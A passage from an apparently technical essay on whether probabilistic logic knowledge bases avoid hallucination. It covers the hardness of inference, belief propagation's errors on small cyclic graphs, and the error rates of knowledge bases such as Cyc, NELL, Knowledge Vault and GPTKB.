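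Dragonevskiy first looked for incoherence in four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05, the threshold he had set in advance for calling the problem negligible. But when he compared a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English about the same statement, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest.

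He then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best bettor. The bettor could trade on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. In the first experiment, the profit from trading on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 for a model with only ordinary training. But two of the four runs became coherent by no longer tracking the truth. A model can do this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

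To prevent this, he added a second penalty for being wrong about known facts. In the next ten runs, the average profit from negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training. The profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new factual questions didn't fall (85% against 83%). A later test showed that the second penalty accounted for some of the improvement on negation, but the improvement across formats came from the bettor.

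The coherence also extended to a kind of bet the model hadn't been trained on, involving chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C". This suggests the model learned more than a trick for the word "not", although the test sets used simple templates.

The method worked less reliably on a model with 7 billion parameters. Negation errors disappeared there too, but accuracy on factual questions fell to 51% in one of the four runs, about the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy also found that this larger model had looked coherent before training partly because it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that always answers 0 or 1 can pass many coherence checks even when many of its answers are wrong. He writes that the method does not affect factual hallucination.

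He also tried a fix that needs no training, using a program to replace the model's probabilities with the closest coherent ones. This raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61% but lowered it on paraphrase pairs from 50% to 47%. Accuracy can fall because making two conflicting answers agree can make the right one wrong. The theorem about squared error doesn't rule this out, because he measured accuracy instead, and his program measured closeness by the largest change to any one probability.

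All of this training covers only small groups of statements. Checking whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of statements grows. A developer can penalise the incoherence that a bettor finds in groups of two or three statements, but nobody can check every combination of statements a language model might make. A probabilistic logic system doesn't need this search because its answers all come from one distribution, but it has to calculate them exactly, which can take just as long.

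## What happens when exact inference is too expensive

A probabilistic logic system's derivations are valid only if it computes exact posteriors. In the dating universe this takes a table of eight rows, but each additional independent fact doubles the number of rows. Developers of large knowledge bases therefore often have to limit what the system can express or accept approximate answers.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

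Exact methods rarely write out the whole table. Coppola's chain of eleven statements about Jack has 2,048 combinations of truth values, but a program can sum over the first statement, then the second, and so on, handling only two at a time. This method is called variable elimination, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of statements it has to handle together. That group has two statements in a chain but can include nearly all the statements in a densely connected knowledge base.

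Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a Bayesian network can encode satisfiability, the problem of whether any combination of truth values makes a logical formula true.

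A modeller can encode the formula "(X or Y) and (not-X or Z)" by giving X, Y and Z a probability of 0.5 each and adding a node that is true when the formula is. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so exact inference gives that node a probability of 0.5. With n variables, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A fast method for exact inference could therefore be used to determine whether a formula has a solution and to count its solutions. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P, which most researchers believe is much harder than NP.

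Exact inference can be intractable even when the rules are simple. The rule that defines Ancestor is a Horn rule, meaning that it draws one conclusion from a list of conditions. Checking whether a set of Horn rules is satisfiable takes time proportional to the set's length. But Roth proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996) that counting the solutions is intractable even when the clauses are very short. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) shows that inference stays hard when "or" is the only connective. For example, suppose a host has a list of pairs of guests and wants at least one guest from each pair to come. It is easy to find one solution, which is for everyone to come. But if each guest independently comes with probability 0.5, the probability that every pair is represented depends on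 the number of solutions, and no known method always counts them in polynomial time.

### Why approximation can be just as hard

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, when estimating a probability given evidence, guaranteeing an error below any fixed bound smaller than 0.5 is NP-hard. A system can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by answering 0.5 to every question. Dagum and Luby also showed that randomised methods can't guarantee a smaller error in polynomial time unless they can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few experts believe is possible.

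For example, suppose a formula has 20 variables, each true with probability 0.5. The probability that the formula is true is at least about one in a million if it has a solution, and zero otherwise. Suppose also that an unrelated event has a probability of one in a trillion, and a reliable witness reports that either the formula is true or this event happened. The posterior probability that the formula is true is then above 0.99999 if it has a solution and 0 if it has none. Even a very rough approximation of the posterior would distinguish these cases and so solve the satisfiability problem.

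Roth showed that approximating the number of solutions is also intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that inference is hard for any particular knowledge base, and for many useful ones it is easy. But a developer can't promise fast, accurate answers for every knowledge base a user might write.

### How instantiation multiplies the work

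A short knowledge base can produce an enormous calculation. Consider the rule that friends of friends are friends:

Friends(x, z) ← Friends(x, y), Friends(y, z)

With 1,000 people, each of the rule's three variables has 1,000 possible values, so the rule has a billion instances. These instances involve a million statements of the form Friends(x, y). Each statement can be true or false, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible worlds, a number with 301,030 digits. In general, a rule with k variables has nᵏ instances over n entities, so doubling the number of people multiplies the instances of this three-variable rule by eight.

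Backward chaining helped in the dating universe because a question about one couple needed only five of the 320 statements. It helps less here because Ann and Bob might be friends through any of the other people, and each of those friendships might depend on further people, so the whole knowledge base can be relevant.

In Markov logic, even scoring a single world requires counting how many instances of each formula are true in it. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) discusses a 2016 method that speeds up learning by allowing a fixed error in this count. It proves that when the permitted error is small enough, the approximate count is no easier to compute in the worst case than the exact one.

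### Belief propagation on a triangle

Coppola uses belief propagation to avoid the exponential running time of exact inference. One pass over the graph takes time proportional to N × 2ⁿ, where N is the number of statements and n is the largest number of inputs to any factor. If n stays small, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. The method is exact on graphs without cycles, but it can give wrong answers on graphs with cycles, even when there are only three statements.

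Suppose A, B and C tend to have the same truth value. Each pair has a weight of 3 if its members agree and 1 if they disagree, and the weight of a world is the product of the three pair weights. Separate evidence gives A a probability of 0.8.

The exact probabilities are easy to calculate. If A is true, the world where B and C are also true has weight 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and each of the other three worlds has weight 3. B agrees with A in worlds with a total weight of 30 out of 36, or five sixths. The weights are the same if A is false, so the links leave the probability of A at 0.8. The probability of B is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.70, and C has the same probability.

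Belief propagation works as follows:

1. All messages start at 0.5, which carries no information.
2. To send a message from one statement to another, the program combines the sender's own evidence with its incoming messages, leaving out the one from the recipient. Call the result p.
3. The program passes p through the link. With weights of 3 and 1, the message is (3p + (1 − p)) / 4, or 0.25 + 0.5p.
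4. The program calculates each statement's probability from its own evidence and all its incoming messages, treating them as independent.
5. It repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

In the first round, A sends B and C the message 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. In the second round, C passes this information to B as the message 0.575. B's two messages both come from the evidence about A, but the program combines them as if they were independent. This raises B to 0.715, already above the exact answer.

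In the third round, the evidence returns to A. Leaving out the recipient's message stops information from going straight back along a link, but not from going around the triangle. B and C have no evidence of their own, but each sends A a message of 0.5375, and the program counts both as new support for A.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| After round 2 | 0.800 | 0.715 |
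| After round 3 | 0.844 | 0.715 |
| When the messages settle | 0.847 | 0.731 |
| Exact answer | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The program therefore reports about 0.85 for A and 0.73 for B. It gives their negations 0.15 and 0.27, so each pair adds up to 1 and passes the check on which Coppola bases his claim about consistency. But both answers are hallucinations under his formal definition, which counts any departure from the exact posterior as one.

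Double counting can also make a system underconfident. If A and C tend to disagree instead, with the other weights and the evidence unchanged, information supporting A returns to A as evidence against it. Belief propagation then gives A a probability of about 0.75, which is too low.

Belief propagation can also give incoherent answers on this second triangle. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) analyses a triangle of the same kind and proves that the probabilities belief propagation gives for its pairs fit no joint distribution. With weights of 3 and 1 and no evidence about A, belief propagation gives 0.75 to each of the statements "A and B agree", "B and C agree" and "A and C disagree". As with the votes of Ann, Bob and Cara, at most two of these can be true, so a bettor who sells a ticket on each at that price gains at least 0.25. Exact inference gives each statement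 about 0.64, so the bettor has no guaranteed profit. A probabilistic logic system that uses approximation can therefore lose the coherence that exact inference provides.

### How well belief propagation works in practice

Coppola replies that these errors are usually negligible. In his March 2026 paper, he tested belief propagation on 100 random versions of each of five small graphs with cycles. It converged in all 500 trials, and the average error on triangles was 0.002. He argues that cycles in real knowledge bases tend to be few and long, with links of moderate strength, and that belief propagation works well under these conditions.

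The errors in the worked triangle are 0.047 and 0.031, although its weights fall within the range he sampled. An average over random weights can hide such cases, and none of his graphs had more than six statements. Logical rules can also be much stronger than his random links. If the weights in the first triangle are 99 for agreeing and 1 for disagreeing, the exact probability of A is still 0.8, but belief propagation gives more than 0.999. *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation* (2024) finds the same pattern in larger graphs where linked variables tend to agree. The approximation is accurate for weak links and becomes unreliable as they strengthen, and this happens sooner in densely connected graphs.

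In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (a 1999 conference paper posted online in 2013), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested the method on more realistic networks. On a network for monitoring intensive-care patients and two kinds of artificial network, it always converged, after about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and its answers were close to the exact ones.

The fourth network, QMR-DT, connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and other findings. Each disease present in a patient has its own independent chance of causing a finding. Murphy and colleagues ran belief propagation on the four patient cases for which exact answers were available, and it settled in none of them. Nearly every probability jumped back and forth between two very different values.

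One cause was that most diseases in the network are rare, with prior probabilities of around one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, the method settled in all four cases and gave good answers. This isn't a practical fix, because the priors need to reflect how common the diseases are. Averaging old and new messages, as Coppola's program does with beliefs, made the jumping less frequent, but some of the answers the method settled on were quite inaccurate. A system that uses belief propagation should therefore at least report when it fails to settle, and even when it settles, its answer may be unreliable.

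Theoretical guarantees have the same limitation. *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima* (Koehler, 2019) proves that belief propagation, given suitable starting messages, converges quickly in a large class of models where linked variables tend to agree. But it converges to the best solution of an approximate problem, and for the first triangle, which belongs to this class, that solution gives the wrong answers.

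Some of these errors can be harmless if the user only needs to know whether a statement is more likely true than false. Murphy and colleagues report an earlier result that in a graph with a single cycle, belief propagation puts the probability of every true-or-false statement in the cycle on the correct side of 0.5, as it does for A and B. This doesn't help a user who acts only when the probability of B is above 0.72. Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) change the algorithm to account for short cycles. Their version would solve the triangle exactly, but long cycles still require an approximation.

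### Restricting the model

A developer can also keep inference exact by allowing only knowledge bases whose graphs have no cycles, but many ordinary facts create cycles. For example, two diseases that share two symptoms form a cycle.

Dagum and Luby found a different restriction in 1997. Their randomised method approximates posteriors in polynomial time, provided the network has no extreme conditional probabilities. For each value of a node, the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across the possible states of the node's parents must not be too large. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle. The logic introduces determinism, because a rule that holds with certainty has only zeros and ones in its table, which makes the ratio infinite. A modeller can soften every rule to allow exceptions, but then the system no longer derives certain conclusions from certain facts.

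#### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as a network of weighted sums and products. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions that make exact inference fast. All the inputs to a sum must cover the same variables, and the inputs to a product must share no variables. A program can then compute an exact probability in a single pass, in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

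In the dating universe, a sum node separates the case where Jack is lonely from the case where he isn't. If he is lonely, Jill can be exciting or not, so that branch contributes 0.3 × 1. If he isn't, she has to be exciting, so that branch contributes 0.7 × 0.6. The sum is 0.72, and a product node multiplies it by the 0.4 probability that Jill likes Jack, which gives 0.288, as before. With dating as the evidence, a second pass through the lonely branch gives 0.12, and dividing by 0.288 gives a posterior probability of 0.42 that Jack is lonely.

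Compiling a knowledge base into a circuit can make it exponentially larger. Compiling it once is worthwhile if the circuit is small enough to store and users ask many questions, but some knowledge bases have no small circuit. Suppose n workers fill n jobs, one each, and every pairing has a weight. The total weight of all possible assignments is called the permanent, and a Markov logic system needs this total to turn weights into probabilities.

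In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix with arbitrary weights. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI released its own proof the same day, and that the best known circuits use about 2ⁿ operations. The theorem doesn't rule out fast methods that use other operations. Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), writes that it is still unknown whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

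A developer can instead learn a circuit of limited size from data. Its answers are exact for the learned distribution, which may differ from the one the developer wanted. Nielsen and colleagues use such a circuit to detect hallucinations in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They train it on the models' internal states during true and false answers, and it flags states that have a low density. On some benchmarks it separates true from false answers almost perfectly. The circuit computes the density exactly, but they had to learn from examples and test whether a low density indicates a falsehood.

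### Sampling and error bounds

A sampling program generates random worlds from the model and counts how often a statement is true. In the dating universe, about 18,000 samples are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the user adds evidence that Jack and Jill are dating, the simplest method discards every world in which they aren't, so it needs about 64,000 samples. For evidence with a probability of one in a million, it would need about 18 billion. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) identifies probabilities close to zero as a particular problem for simulation. Better methods discard fewer samples, but the hardness results mean they can't be fast in every case.

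Separate sampling runs can also give slightly different probabilities for equivalent questions. A program can prevent this by using one set of samples for all its answers. Because the samples form a probability distribution, the answers are coherent, though they still differ from the exact posteriors.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that most of the error guarantees they examine don't make the problem easier in the worst case. The exception is a guarantee that the answer is, with high probability, within a chosen factor of the correct count. A method with this guarantee can run efficiently with the help of a satisfiability solver, a program that finds solutions to logical formulas and often works well on practical problems. However, the solver may still take too long, and the user has to accept a small chance that the answer falls outside the bound. The researchers consider approximations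 without any error bound, such as belief propagation on graphs with cycles, inappropriate for decisions like diagnosing a life-threatening disease.

*9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook at artint.info, explains that some methods return a range that is certain to contain the exact probability. Returning such a range is the best way to defend the argument when exact inference takes too much computation. "The probability of B is between 0.65 and 0.75" follows validly from the triangle, whereas "the probability of B is 0.73" does not. The range may be too wide to be useful, and in the worst case the program may not narrow it beyond "between 0 and 1" in the time available.

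### Consequences that no reasoner has time to derive

Every reasoner with finite time has similar limits, including people and language models. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is a 7. Pi is the same in every possible world, so full coherence would require giving this claim a probability of 0 or 1. Philosophers call knowing every consequence of one's beliefs logical omniscience. Nobody has it, and for someone who can't calculate the digit, 0.1 is a more sensible answer than a guess of 0 or 1.

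*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of reasonable probabilities for when exact inference takes too much computation. It modifies the Dutch book test by limiting the bettor's computing power. Each day, one program sets prices for tickets on mathematical statements while another slowly lists theorems. The prices pass the test if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make its possible winnings grow without limit while keeping its possible losses bounded. A trader that must calculate a remote digit of pi to make a profit doesn't count against the prices until it has had time to do so.

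Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program simulates more and more traders with limited budgets, and each day chooses prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. The price of every provable statement approaches 1, and in the limit all the prices form a coherent distribution. The program can also learn patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if no fast method predicts certain digits of pi better than chance, the price of the statement that one of those digits is 7 approaches 0.1 long before anyone calculates the digit.

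This guarantee is much weaker than validity. On any given day the program's prices can still be inconsistent with one another, and the theory gives no computable deadline by which a particular theorem's price must be close to 1. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

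## How a consistent system can still be wrong

A system with enough time to compute every posterior exactly will produce coherent probabilities that follow from its stored model. Those probabilities can still mislead the user if the knowledge base contains falsehoods, or if the model combines true facts in the wrong way. Better inference can't fix either problem, because the inference is already exact.

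### Filling a knowledge base by hand

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form. Its assertions include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). Textbooks and encyclopedias leave out facts this obvious, so Lenat's team wrote them by hand.

Building Cyc took much more work than planned. According to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the original estimate was 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, but by 2017 the project had used about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, and Cyc contained 21 million axioms and rules. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives higher totals of 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The cost per entry is about $6 by the first set of figures and $7 by the second.

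Even careful people write false rules. Cyc's rule that people are awake when they eat has exceptions, because some people with sleep disorders eat while asleep. If Jack is doing this, a system that applies the rule without exceptions will validly derive from "Jack is eating" the false conclusion that he is awake. The modeller could give the rule a probability of 0.999, but has little reason to if they haven't thought of the exception.

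### Extracting entries from the web

A program can fill a knowledge base faster by reading. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, searched web pages for text patterns and stored the facts it found. Carlson (2010) reported that an early version had stored 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, about 74% of them correct. The journalist Steve Lohr later reported 390,000 facts, 87% of them correct. NELL's accuracy fell from about 90% after the first month to 71% two months later.

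The errors spread because NELL used its stored facts to learn new patterns, then used those patterns to find more facts. In its best-known mistake, it classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Having read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it then inferred from "I deleted my files" that files were probably baked goods too.

NELL checked each new entry for consistency with its stored entries, using rules such as "every athlete is a person" and "no city is a person", and rejected any that conflicted. This stopped some errors, but a false entry that broke no rule could still get in. The check could also keep an error in place, because if NELL had already stored a city as a person, it would have rejected the correct entry listing it as a city.

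Google researchers ran 12 extraction programs over more than a billion web pages and collected 1.6 billion triples, which are statements made up of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Tom Cruise, birth date, 3 July 1962". In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues compared these triples with Freebase, a knowledge base whose entries people had verified. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and predicate. They left out the rest. Only about 30% of the triples they could judge were true.

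Most of the errors came from the extraction programs. In a sample of 25 false triples, 44% misidentified the words that stated the fact, and 44% linked a name to the wrong thing, for example by confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel. Another 20% had the wrong predicate, such as editor instead of author. Only 4% repeated a false statement from the website. (Some triples had more than one error.)

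The researchers therefore gave each triple a probability, based partly on how many programs and pages supported it. With their improved method, triples with a probability above 0.9 were true 94% of the time. Those below 0.1 were true 20% of the time, so the low probabilities were less reliable. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting knowledge base, which had 271 million triples with a probability of at least 0.9. The system also used existing knowledge to judge new claims. For example, if a program extracted the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the fact that he was US president would count against it.

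Knowledge Vault is good evidence for storing probabilities, because its probabilities separated 271 million fairly reliable triples, about a sixth of the total, from a mass of errors. But even with perfect calibration, up to 27 million of those triples (10%) could be false. Dong said in a 2014 talk that the Knowledge Graph behind Google's search results required 99% accuracy.

### Asking a language model to write the entries

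Language models have made entries far cheaper. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote in 18 days for $14,136. A program asked the model for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about everything named in the answers, and so on to a depth of ten layers. It collected 100 million triples, at about a seventieth of a cent each. One of Cyc's general rules can replace many triples, so comparing cost per entry overstates GPTKB's advantage, but the difference in cost is still enormous.

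An automatic check against web search results rated 75.5% of 1,000 sampled triples as true, 5% as plausible and 19.5% as false. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple listed William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. He had represented the 17th and died in 1901.

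The newest version is much more accurate. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a knowledge base of 38.4 million triples that a program extracted from GPT-5.1. People who checked 200 of them found 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest in between. An automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false.

Part of the improvement may come from clearer entries. GPTKB 2.0 attaches a description to each entity, so a reader can tell whether "Munich" means the city or the film. Without these descriptions, the automatic judge rated only 80% of the triples as true.

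| Knowledge base | How it got its entries | Triples or beliefs | Share found true |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, early version | Extraction from the web | 242,000 | 74% |
| Knowledge Vault, most probable triples | Extraction from the web plus prior knowledge | 271 million | About 90% of those with probability 0.9 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% |

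The researchers used different tests, so small differences in the last column mean little. If the human check of GPTKB 2.0 is representative, about 770,000 of its triples are false. The risk of error also grows with the number of entries a conclusion depends on. If each entry independently has a 94.5% chance of being true, the ten entries behind a valid derivation have only a 57% chance of all being true.

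### What a consistency check can catch

Coppola wants to use language models as annotators, so their errors would enter his knowledge base as facts. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, gives an example. GPTKB's entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham is mostly correct, but the language model invented his spouse. In a chat, this error would be one false sentence in one answer, but in a knowledge base it becomes a premise from which rules derive more false facts. A rule that marriage is mutual will derive that the invented person is married to Cham, and other rules will derive in-laws.

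The consistency check in Coppola's plan would catch many real errors. In GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family relations between fictional characters and real people, and a "children" relation whose values included both names and numbers. Simple rules about types would flag both kinds of error.

But an invented spouse for Cham breaks no rule if the knowledge base lists no other spouse for him. The McKinley triple would fail a consistency check only if the knowledge base also recorded his death and had a rule that current representatives must be alive. When two entries do conflict, the check doesn't determine which one is false, so the language model can restore consistency by changing the true one.

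Human review would help. Coppola says that at the present stage, people correct what the model writes, and he argues that the model only has to be good enough that correcting its work is faster than starting from scratch. But at one minute per triple, reviewing GPTKB 2.0 would take about 320 person-years, close to the original estimate for building Cyc.

A safeguard that takes less work is to give model-written entries a probability below 1, so that conclusions from long derivations are suitably uncertain. Using the same probability for every entry would be crude because error rates differ by topic. In the sample from GPTKB v1.5, 17.5% of the triples about locations were false, compared with 27.3% of those about politics. Estimating a probability for each triple, as Knowledge Vault does, is better but requires evidence from outside the language model.

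### True numbers in the wrong model

Even if every stored number is right, the system can calculate a wrong answer from them. In Coppola's March 2026 paper, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8 and she likes him with probability 0.4. The paper's formula puts the probability that they date at about 0.73, but it should be 0.32 if they date when, and only when, they like each other and their feelings are independent.

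His formula adds log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

ln(0.8 / 0.2) + ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

Converting 0.98 back to a probability gives 0.73. Coppola traces this method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it at Bletchley Park to combine independent pieces of evidence about a single hypothesis.

Without logarithms, the formula is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), where 0.32 is the probability that Jack and Jill like each other and 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) is the probability that neither likes the other. It leaves out one-sided liking, which is the most probable outcome here, at 0.56. Leaving out the mixed cases is correct for two witnesses to the same event, because the event either happened or didn't, but Jack can like Jill without her liking him.

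Coppola notes that equal and opposite evidence cancels to 0.5, which he considers the right result for uncertain reasoning. It is right when two witnesses disagree, but not when a conclusion requires two conditions to both be true. Jack and Jill should date only if they like each other, so if he likes her with probability 0.9 and she likes him with probability 0.1, the probability that they date should be 0.09, not 0.5.

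The figure of 0.32 also depends on the assumption that one person's feelings don't affect the other's. The table shows how much the answer can change while the two inputs stay at 0.8 and 0.4.

| What the model assumes | Probability that they date |
|---|---|
| Both must like each other, and their feelings are independent | 0.32 |
| Both must like each other, and Jill likes Jack only if he likes her | 0.40 |
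| Both must like each other, and their feelings clash as often as the numbers allow | 0.20 |
| It is enough for one to like the other, and their feelings are independent | 0.88 |
| The numbers are independent reports on whether they date, which was as likely as not beforehand | 0.73 |

Each answer is exact under its own assumption. With a cut-off of 0.5, a system would answer "no" under the first three assumptions and "yes" under the last two. Checking the arithmetic doesn't show which assumption is right, so the modeller has to know how people start dating.

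#### Two websites with one source

False independence is especially common when a system combines sources. Suppose two websites report that a concert has sold out. Each is right 80% of the time, and before the reports the concert was as likely as not to have sold out. If the websites are independent, the probability that it has sold out is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If both websites copied the same press release, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.8. Treating ten copies as independent would raise the probability above 0.999999, even though there is still a 20% chance that the press release is wrong.

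A probabilistic logic system can represent copying. The modeller adds a node for the press release, makes both reports depend on it, and gets a probability of 0.8. If there is only a 50% chance that the second website copied the first, the probability is about 0.86. The defenders are therefore right that the formalism can handle the problem, but someone first has to suspect that the websites share a source.

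Dong and colleagues ran into this problem at Google. One method they tested assumes that sources are independent and that there are a hundred equally likely wrong values, and it starts by treating each source as right 80% of the time. On these assumptions, a second source that agrees with the first raises the probability of a value from 0.8 to more than 0.999, because independent sources would rarely pick the same wrong value. This reasoning fails when sources agree because an error was copied.

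In their data, triples found by more extraction programs were generally more accurate. But accuracy dropped sharply between eight programs and nine, mainly because some of the programs were related and made similar mistakes. Accuracy also dropped for triples found on around 1,000 web pages, where one program had made the same error on many pages. Methods existed for detecting copying between pairs of sources, but the researchers thought they required too much computation for more than a billion pages.

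### What a contradiction does

A knowledge base with many sources will eventually contain a contradiction. In classical logic, one contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose the knowledge base contains both "Jack and Jill are dating" and "Jack and Jill are not dating". The first entry implies "Jack and Jill are dating, or the moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second entry rules out the part about dating, so it validly follows that the moon is made of cheese.

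Exact inference over possible worlds fails differently. If both entries are certain, no possible world satisfies them, so the posterior is zero divided by zero and the system cannot return an answer. This is inconvenient, but it exposes the problem.

Weighted rules settle on a compromise. In Markov logic, a modeller might give "Jack and Jill are dating" a weight of 2 and its negation a weight of 1.6. The probability that they are dating is then

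e² / (e² + e^1.6) ≈ 0.60

The contradiction does not affect the claim about the moon. If the weights reflect how reliable the two sources are, 0.60 is also a sensible estimate. But a compromise can hide the disagreement. With equal weights the probability is 0.5, the same as with no information. A doctor would want to know whether two good tests disagree or no test has been done.

Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines one of these logics with a language model. For each basic statement, the model is asked whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The system can then distinguish a conflict (two yeses) from a lack of knowledge (two noes). In the paper's example, the model could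 neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, since Indigenous people and Norse explorers had arrived earlier.

Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound when a language model supplies its facts. The proof holds for any set of answers the model gives, including false ones. The program also stores and reuses each verdict, which keeps the reasoning stable but preserves any wrong verdict throughout.

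### Finding and correcting mistakes

Defenders of explicit knowledge can accept all these examples and reply that such mistakes are easy to repair. For example, a program derived that Alice is Charlie's ancestor from the false entry Parent(Bob, Charlie). A user who doubts the conclusion can ask for its proof, which contains only two facts and a rule, then check the facts and delete the false one. Every conclusion that depended on that entry disappears unless it has another proof. If the system keeps a log, its operator can also list everyone who received an answer based on the false entry.

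Coppola adds that a change to a fact takes effect immediately, without retraining or the risk of losing other knowledge. This is a strong argument for explicit knowledge in areas such as medicine and law, where people need to find out why an answer was wrong and prevent the same error. Google's work also supports this argument, because the researchers recorded which program had extracted each triple and from which page, so they could separate a website's errors from those of their own software. Fixing one faulty program can remove errors from millions of entries.

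But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the system cannot hallucinate, in the sense of stating falsehoods. The reply also works only if someone notices the mistake. A false conclusion with a neat proof may look more trustworthy than it should, and a user who has no reason to doubt it won't check its premises.

A proof also has to rest on evidence. GPTKB 2.0 lets users see how the program reached each entry and decided which entity a name referred to. But *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), the paper on how it was built, acknowledges that the knowledge base contains no evidence for why a user should trust a fact, and that it preserves the language model's errors and outdated information. If the model invented a person's spouse, a user could trace that entry only to the model's answer.

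Tracing works less well when the model is wrong. In the concert example, the proof contains two real reports and a correct calculation, and no single entry is false. But the modeller left out the fact that both websites copied the same press release, and a proof doesn't list omissions. An expert might spot this one, and would find it more easily in an explicit model than in a neural network.

Deleting an error may not remove its effects if the system has already learned from it. NELL had used its entry about Internet cookies to learn about files, so Tom Mitchell, who led the project, had to correct the entry and also restart NELL's learning about baked goods. A system can avoid this by recording which entries and weights each later one depends on, but after a correction it has to recalculate everything that depends on the corrected entry.

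Correcting a fact is harder in a language model than in a knowledge base, where updating a thousand entries is routine. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested model editing, which changes a model's parameters directly, as a way to repair factual errors. The method gave promising results for fewer than 1,000 facts. The models and methods were much older than today's, so that figure may no longer apply.

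Editing one fact in a language model may also leave related facts unchanged. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of statements naming a person's spouse had a matching statement in the other direction. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing statement in 100 of the unmatched cases, it gave the right name in 9%, no name in 13% and a wrong name in the rest. The model probably does better overall, because they tested only cases where the match was missing. Still, a developer who corrects the name of Ann's husband can't assume that the model will name Ann when asked who his wife is. In a knowledge base, a rule that marriage is mutual lets the system derive the second fact from the first.

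Most developers can correct a language model without editing its parameters by putting the correction in its input or connecting it to a database. The correction then takes effect immediately, though the model may still fail to use it or use it incorrectly. If a shop changes thousands of prices every day, they belong in a database, whether a logic program or a language model answers customers.

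## Answering, abstaining and the limits of coverage

When a shop's database has no price for a lamp, a search finds nothing, and the shop can tell the customer so. A language model that has never seen the price may make up a plausible one. Much of the appeal of explicit knowledge comes from abstaining, or declining to answer, in cases like this, but a system doesn't need logic to abstain. A fairer comparison would let the language model decline too, or make the logic system answer every question.

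### Why language models guess

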